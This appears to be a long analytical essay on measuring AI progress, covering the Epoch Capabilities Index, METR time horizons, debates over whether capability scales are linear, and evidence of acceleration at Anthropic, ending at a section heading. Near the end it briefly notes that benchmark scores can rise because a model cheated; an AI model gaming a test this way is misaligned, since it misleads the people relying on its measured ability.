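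Compute explains little of Astra's jump. On the standard harness, its highest-scoring run was also its cheapest, at $26,098 for the whole test, while the run without extended reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. With the adapter, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, the winning entry scored 72.56% on hidden games, and Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor.

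If only scores from the standard harness count, Astra was two years ahead of a straight line through the March and July records (0.51% and 7.78%), but two months ahead of a line through the same records on a log-odds scale. The log-odds line is more useful because it comes closer to the November record, Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% on the same harness. It predicts 69% for that month, while the straight line predicts 16%. The record was about two months ahead of the log-odds line in September and less than one month ahead in November, so Astra's lead over the trend shrank and did not start a period of faster progress. With so few scores, though, one more model can change the result. ARC Prize lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but doesn't specify the harness. If that score came from the standard harness, Astra was three months ahead of the straight line and not ahead of the log-odds line.

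## Can many benchmarks be joined on one scale?

ARC-AGI has gone through three versions since 2019, and scores on different versions can't be compared directly. Tracking progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts requires a scale that covers many of them. As Ho and colleagues point out, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning.

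Researchers have two main ways to build a longer scale. Epoch AI infers ability from scores on dozens of benchmarks, while METR measures it by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if a third model took both tests. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and three models have these scores:

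| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

On the logistic curve, a score of 50% means a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 88% puts the model 2 units above that level, 73% puts it 1 unit above, and 27% puts it 1 unit below. Model B is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model C is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, which makes it 4 units more capable than model A.

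Ho and colleagues do this for all their scores at once. They collected results from Epoch AI's own tests and from outside sources, and left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

They assume that scores follow the logistic curve described earlier, σ( α(*C* − *D*) ), with 179 unknown abilities (*C*), 38 difficulties (*D*) and 38 slopes (α). A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values stops the estimates from becoming extreme where data are scarce. The calculation takes a few seconds.

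The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. If a model has an ability of 3 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, the number inside σ is 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1. Adding 10 to both the ability and the difficulty doesn't change it. Neither does doubling them both and halving the slope, which gives 1 × (6 − 5) = 1. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Without a fixed reference, values from two versions of the data wouldn't be comparable.

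On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time. When Ho and colleagues plotted the best models' abilities against their release dates, they found a roughly straight line rising 0.55 units a year, the rate used earlier to estimate how long benchmarks last. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at that rate.

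One weakness is that the method uses only a benchmark's total score, not the results on individual items. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on every model's estimated ability without adding any questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of this scale, the ECI, in different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and were about 0.84 units apart on the original scale. One original unit is therefore roughly 24 ECI points, and a gain of 0.55 units is about 13 points.

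Epoch AI has also changed how it fits the curve, and now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about ability.

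Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with ECI values for 264 models released since the start of 2023. If a model has several results on a benchmark, Epoch AI uses the best one.

Every new result can slightly change the whole scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI may shift even if no one has retested it, because new scores for other models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks used to score it.

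A single number also leaves out a model's particular strengths, as the results on GeoBench showed. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the fitted curves accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues cite Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that a second number captured much of what the first one missed. The second number was high for models that were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

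Other proposals use more axes. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the scale with four kinds of ability, adds human test-takers, and questions whether people and AI models belong on a single axis. The *ADELE technical blog* recommends defining a moderate number of basic abilities in advance instead of extracting a few from existing benchmarks. More axes describe a model better, but they don't give a single measure of how fast AI is improving.

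### METR's time horizon

METR's scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. In its software tests, several professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, too few people succeeded or METR couldn't get valid times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

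AI models then attempt the same tasks, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, describes a group of research-engineering tasks for which the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

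chance of success = σ( β( log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* ) )

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls each time *t* doubles. The fit estimates β and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the number inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives two points on the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. Those two points imply a β of about 0.7, which determines the rest of the curve:

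| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 15 hours | 6% |

A one-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work. It also doesn't mean that the model itself works for an hour, because the method ignores how long the AI takes.

The estimate gets less precise once a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few tasks are left near its 50% point. This is why the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the best estimate and a lower end a little under half of it. The model's successes on tasks of several hours rule out a very short horizon, but there were too few longer tasks to rule out a long one. Cotra adds that the times for long tasks are more often estimates than measurements.

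Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the task's length. A tenth attempt at a task that a model has already failed nine times therefore adds little information, and METR needs new long tasks to narrow its intervals.

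Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that it was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better than METR's on groups of tasks left out of the fit, mostly because they did better on models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

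### A straight line and an exponential

The best models' ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. To compare the two scales, Ho and colleagues took a random 60% of the AI models that had both an ability estimate and a time horizon, fitted a formula to them, and tested it on the rest. The formula was

time horizon in minutes = exp( 3.69 × *C* − 4.58 )

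so ability is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon. The table starts at GPT-4's ability and adds 0.55 units a year.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Increase in horizon since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

The second column rises by the same amount every year, and the third is multiplied by 7.6. The same models therefore appear to improve steadily when judged only by their abilities, and at a rapidly increasing pace when judged only by their horizons.

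The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but its errors for individual models can still be sizeable. For example, it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 37 minutes, while METR's figure is 59 minutes.

METR's data show the same relationship. Nguyen and Fithian used AI models' successes and failures to estimate both each model's ability and how hard each task was for AI. After a change of units, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's original time horizons. Even the share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six percentage points each time the horizon doubles, so a graph of that share over time would not show an exponential.

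### The y-axis objection

The same progress can look linear or exponential. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (4 August 2026) that neither picture is right.

Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks. Lewis argues that existing measures of AI can usually show which model is better but not by how much.

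The first problem is that the ECI's intervals come from the assumed curve. Lewis doesn't think the choice between a logistic curve and a straight line matters much for the overall trend. A greater concern is the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, one could replace every ability with its exponential, bend each benchmark's curve to compensate, and predict the same scores. The data would then determine only the order of the models. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should have curves of the same shape.

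People also choose benchmarks to suit the current models, which can distort the scale. Lewis gives the example of a scale that only ranks models. A company could release one very strong model and move up one place, or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to that model and appear to make enormous progress. Benchmarks could distort the scale more subtly, because designers want tests that separate the leading models. When reasoning models arrived, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. "General ability" may therefore mean something slightly different at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

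In Epoch AI's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. This is consistent with a change in what the scale measures, but Lewis calls it far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have items of more similar difficulty, in which case the method would correctly attribute the steeper curves to the benchmarks and not to the models.

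METR's scale could have a similar fault, because it joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones. Agreement between the two scales is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The scales also partly overlap, since METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks. An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, argues that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

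Time horizons do have a real zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis argues that they give absurd results as a measure of ability. The horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have added more ability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Multiplying two small numbers takes seconds, while a hard university problem might take one person an hour and another several weeks. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The measured length also depends on who does the task. On some tasks from METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to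 do them for timing, so a two-hour task would be a 12-minute task by the engineers' times. If the ratio were the same for every task, all time horizons would be a tenth as long but would grow at the same rate.

Even a perfect scale for answering test questions might not measure the ability people care about. Being good at mathematics, for example, is not the same as answering benchmark questions about it. Chess ratings largely avoid this problem because they are based on winning games, which is almost the same as being good at chess.

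### Replies to the objection

Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. At least one result fits badly with impressiveness as the test. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that their estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch shows that the intervals depend on the assumptions. The ECI now leaves out models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse, so it can no longer be used to check this comparison.

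Another reply is that scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, as do people's scores on different intelligence tests. A reader made this point in a comment on the post's LessWrong copy, and Lewis agreed that it supports the idea of a general ability. But these correlations are much better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them, because stretching part of the scale would still leave the correlations high.

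Another reader proposed taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential curve into a straight line. This makes the graph easier to read, but the straight line can't show that the logarithm is the true measure of ability, because any steadily rising trend becomes a straight line on a suitable scale.

"AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem" is more favourable to time horizons because hours of human work are a real-world quantity, unlike points on a mixed set of questions. This is a good reason to use time horizons to describe what a model can do, but a weaker reason to think that a model with twice the horizon is twice as useful. Lewis notes that as horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to an uncertain gain of about 20%. Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue and employment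 the least bad summary of AI progress, although they lag behind the technology and are affected by many other things.

Perhaps the best defence of these scales is that forecasting requires only a pattern that continues, not equal intervals. Ho and colleagues' formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 one of 3 hours in August 2025. A straight line through those two horizons predicts less than 5 hours for November 2026, while a straight line through the two models' abilities, converted into a horizon at the end, predicts 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month, though on different tasks. The second forecast was much closer, whether or not the step in ability from 1.60 to 2.65 is really as large as the step from 2.65 to 3.70. This is a single example chosen with hindsight, and the pattern could still break.

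### What the order of models can show

Even if only the order of the models is reliable, it shows that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 and that the best models have kept improving. It also shows how far behind a developer is in time. If a company releases a model that matches GPT-5 nine months after GPT-5 came out, it was nine months behind, whatever the units. Ho and colleagues' estimate that the ten best models were within about four months of one another does depend on the units, because they divided a difference in ability by a yearly rate of improvement. Comparing the dates on which developers reached the same score would avoid that.

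Comparisons of the training compute needed to reach the same level of ability also remain valid. If a new model matches an older one with a sixth of the compute, developers have become six times as efficient at reaching that level. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by about this much each year, but their calculation assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their estimate ranged from fourfold to twentyfold, depending on which family of models they used to fit that line.

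Success rates on particular tasks can be measured without a scale of ability. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting the chance that each new model completes a 15-minute task, a one-hour task, a four-hour task and so on. Such a graph would show whether AI can do a certain kind of work, even if people disagree about how much more capable that makes it.

If a scale only ranks models, it can't support claims about the size of an improvement, such as that ability is growing exponentially, that it doubled last year, or that one new model was a bigger advance than another. It also can't show that progress has sped up or slowed down, because stretching or squeezing the scale can straighten any bend in a rising curve without changing the models' order.

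The ECI may still show more than the order of models by ability. Lewis concedes that people can often tell a very large gap from a small one, and that ability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in its 250th power. A change in the trend is therefore some evidence that the rate of progress has really changed if it is large and lasting, but very little evidence if it is small.

Comparing developers' curves can also reveal a fault in the scale itself. If the scale stretches at a certain level of ability, every developer's curve should bend when its models reach that level, so developers a year behind should show the bend a year later. If a new training method made everyone improve faster at the same time, the curves should bend on about the same date, at different levels of ability. The test isn't perfect, because developers who are behind may also adopt new methods later.

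## Did progress speed up between 2024 and 2026?

Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best models have improved about twice as fast as before, at least in mathematics and programming. Results from several datasets are reasonably consistent on this. Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, but there is less evidence for this. Much of that evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, and part of the rise comes from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview.

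A graph of record scores can get steeper without a lasting change in the rate of progress, either because of a single jump or because developers change when they release their models. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains 14 ECI points a year, and the developer releases a new version every six months. Its best public model is three months old on average, which puts the public record 3.5 points behind the internal model. If the developer starts releasing every two months, the average lag falls to one month, or 1.2 points. The public record gains an extra 2.3 points during the switch, about two months of progress, and then goes back to rising at the old rate.

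### A break in 2024

Ho and colleagues built a simple detector for accelerations. It fits two straight lines to the abilities of the best models, one before a break and one after it, and estimates the date of the break as well as the slopes. It reports an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one.

They first tested the detector on simulated scores. When they doubled the simulated rate of progress, the detector picked up the change within two or three months, with moderate noise. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations with steady progress. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. One likely reason is that the computer can pick whichever date gives the best bend, and only a few record-setting models determine the slope after that date.

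In the real data, the detector put the break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units of ability a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as much. This is just under the threshold of two, but the threshold is arbitrary, and the false alarms are a bigger problem. If the detector always caught a real doubling, an alarm would be 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. For someone who started at 50%, an alarm would then raise the probability of an acceleration to 72%. That figure would be 88% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 65% with the highest.

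The date is also odd, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months after the supposed break. A jump in the measure could explain the early date. Suppose a measure rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 5 points at the end of the first year, and then rises by 20 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one half a year before the jump. A fit whose two lines have to meet would therefore put the break too early.

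The pattern appears in a small sample of four OpenAI models, where reasoning models brought both a jump and faster improvement. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier, and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-5 is also 0.49 units above o1-mini, but it came out only eleven months later, and both are reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, it was about 0.19 units above the line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or nine months ahead of it.

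### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI tested the same question in April 2026 by checking how well different curves predict the performance of later models. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This penalises curves that fit noise in the past data, because they usually predict badly.

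The table lists the eight curves. In the formulas, *y* is the measure of ability and *t* is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models may start higher and improve at a different rate |
| Broken line | One line with at most one break | The rate may change once |
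| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The rate rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The rate grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Ability becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

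Epoch AI applied these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML. It found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures, and the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, however, so the data can't show whether the rate changed once or has been rising all along. Suppose a measure gains 10 points a year for two years and then 20 points a year for two more. The quadratic curve 5*t* + 2.5*t*² stays within 2.5 points of this path, a difference that is easy to miss when results are scattered. The choice between them matters much more for forecasting than for describing the past, because two years later the curve would be at 120, while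 the original path, still gaining 20 points a year, would be at 100.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. Only about one year of data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. WeirdML also allows a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setting. If the second reason is right, the acceleration was real but uneven, and an index made mostly of programming and mathematics would exaggerate it.

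Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases could explain the 2024 speed-up. It repeated the analysis with record-setting models only, with the main numbered releases from three developers, with the best score available on each day, and with a line drawn between successive records. The conclusions were the same each time, so release frequency probably isn't the explanation.

The cause is harder to isolate because, within a few months, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more computing time for each answer, and had them write out long chains of reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes. The analysis stops in April 2026, which is too early to say much about whether progress sped up a second time.

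### How fast do time horizons double?

Ability is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time means steady progress in ability, and a shorter one means acceleration. The first three rows of the table come from ryan_greenblatt in August 2025. METR (2026) calculated the fourth in January with its larger set of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues reported the last in November.

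| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10-fold |

The rate at which horizons double has therefore gone up by a factor of about 1.9 from the long-run trend. This is close to the 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found with dozens of benchmarks, although the periods differ. Their formula for converting ability into time horizons gives another comparison:

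doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / (3.69 × yearly gain in ability)

With the slopes before and after the break that Ho and colleagues found, it gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. Some agreement with METR's doubling times is expected, because Ho and colleagues fitted the 3.69 to METR's horizons.

Most of the table's five rows overlap, so they aren't independent measurements. The fourth row, for example, averages the slower progress of 2023 with the faster progress of 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, the first hint of a speed-up rested on only six data points. The post put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

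It also predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. A developer that spends 1% of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else, but one that already spends 50% would use its whole budget by doubling it. By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't come. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, though not clearly faster than at the start of the year.

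Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that affects only long tasks could still change the doubling time. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Suppose a model with a one-hour horizon is followed 17 months later by one with a 27-hour horizon. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the people who timed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, the slower group would have taken 54 hours on tasks at the newer model's horizon. That adds one doubling over the same 17 months, which shortens the doubling time to 3 months.

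New tasks can bias the trend the other way. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the longer tasks researchers add could include another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. If a 40-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 10-hour one, a model could quadruple its horizon with a small improvement. This warning applies to the November estimate, which relies on new and harder tasks. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain the earlier speed-up. The best models had passed it by early 2025, so it would have made horizons grow unusually fast before then.

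METR also skips some models entirely and measures others well after their release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This matters little for a trend over several years, but a missing model could noticeably change the slope over six months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in cybersecurity skills. Critics replied that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

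Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, using a method similar to the ECI's. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line through earlier models, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The trend line begins only in early 2025, so it covers little more than a year, and a few different scores near its start could have changed its slope.

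Some of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic shared in April was much stronger.

Other critics relied on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on known software flaws, where the model's score was on trend. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve as intended, and suspects that the highest achievable score is even lower than this implies. Near that ceiling, even a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly, so an on-trend score is weak evidence against a jump.

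The gap was easier to see on tests where models were further from the maximum score. On CyScenarioBench, for example, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. But newer tests like these have few results for older models, so they are less useful for measuring the earlier trend.

Evidence from outside benchmarks is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious software flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a sudden gain in AI ability, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI concludes that the jump in ability is clear for exploiting known flaws but uncertain for finding new ones.

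Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in general ability. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, it scored 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was back near that line. Taken alone, these two results fit a jump limited to one model at least as well as the start of faster progress, and only results from later models could show which it was.

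### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research there. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

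Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

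At the low end of 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes the first year of reasoning models. If the estimate of 1.9 is right, that acceleration comes on top of most of the speed-up that Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI found.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how much of the rise could come from Mythos. The new trend gains about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Over a year, the difference is 14 points, and the 5.8-point lead of Mythos Preview covers less than half of it. To gain the rest, models would have had to improve at about 1.5 times the old rate. dprkay's own fit gives a similar answer, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

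A jump followed by a moderate acceleration is hard to distinguish from METR's larger acceleration without a jump. If the slope were 1.63 times the old one, scores would rise about 25 points a year, compared with 29 on METR's line. The forecasts diverge by only 4 points a year, so it could take more than a year of new models to tell which is more accurate.

A single jump fits the data less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with only public models, one could argue for one step at Mythos and no other change. But METR's graph also includes internal models that Anthropic hasn't released, and their results keep rising too quickly for one step to explain. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

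The smaller Opus models are also evidence against a one-off jump. Opus 4.7 was near the old line, but Opus 5.5 was close to the line through the Mythos models. dprkay calculates that the Opus models were gaining 34.8 points a year, which can't last long if the larger Mythos models gain only 27 to 29, because Opus would soon overtake them. Part of the rise may be Opus catching up with Mythos, since Anthropic could train Opus on Mythos's outputs.

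Internal models can also distort a trend through their dates. A developer normally has a model for some time before releasing it, so if a graph uses release dates for earlier models and completion dates for the latest internal ones, the newest points appear too early. At 15 points a year, a three-month difference amounts to almost 4 points. The effect may be small here because, in dprkay's reading, two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

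### One company or the whole frontier?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic did.

Anthropic may also have caught up. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has an ability of 2.26, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, has 2.51. At the usual rate of 0.55 units a year, Anthropic was more than five months behind. While a company closes such a gap, it improves faster than the frontier, even if the frontier keeps its old pace.

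Record scores across all developers can start rising faster even when no developer speeds up, because a developer that was improving faster all along can take the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

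### Causes and missing evidence

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI helping staff with research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

If researchers began to work faster when they got access to Mythos, better models should have appeared only after a delay, because changing how they work and training new models both take time. dprkay therefore thinks the acceleration would have to begin with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, and suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Hiring may have played a part. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

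Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and to describe which conclusions depended on it.

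In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Do time horizons show a second speed-up?

If ability had grown twice as fast since October 2025, horizons should have doubled in half the time. Horizons rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 3.8 months. At that pace, the best horizon a year later would have been about 45 hours. With progress 1.4 times as fast, it would have been about 110 hours, and with progress twice as fast, about 400 hours.

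The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 amounts to a doubling every five months since Opus 4.5, which would be a slowdown.

The change of tasks makes that comparison unreliable. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, Opus 4.5 would have had a shorter horizon on them too, and the growth since then would be larger. If its horizon on the new tasks were half as long as on the old ones, the doubling time would fall from five months to 3.5. That would agree with Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6 months, but it still wouldn't show that the rate of progress had doubled. The doubling time would be 1.9 months only if Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 20 minutes on the new tasks, which is hard to believe.

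Both of METR's November results could still be right. The time horizons describe public models from all developers, while the estimate of 1.9 describes Anthropic's models and includes unreleased ones. If the second speed-up has happened mostly in Anthropic's unreleased models, public time horizons would show little of it until those models, or others as good, come out.

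## When does a higher score not mean more ability?

A faster rise in scores is evidence of faster progress only if the scores still reflect what models can do. A score can also rise because a model was trained on the questions or their format, was given more attempts, or cheated. It can stall because the remaining questions are faulty. Some of these distortions build up gradually over many models, while others cause a sudden jump.

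### Questions in the training data

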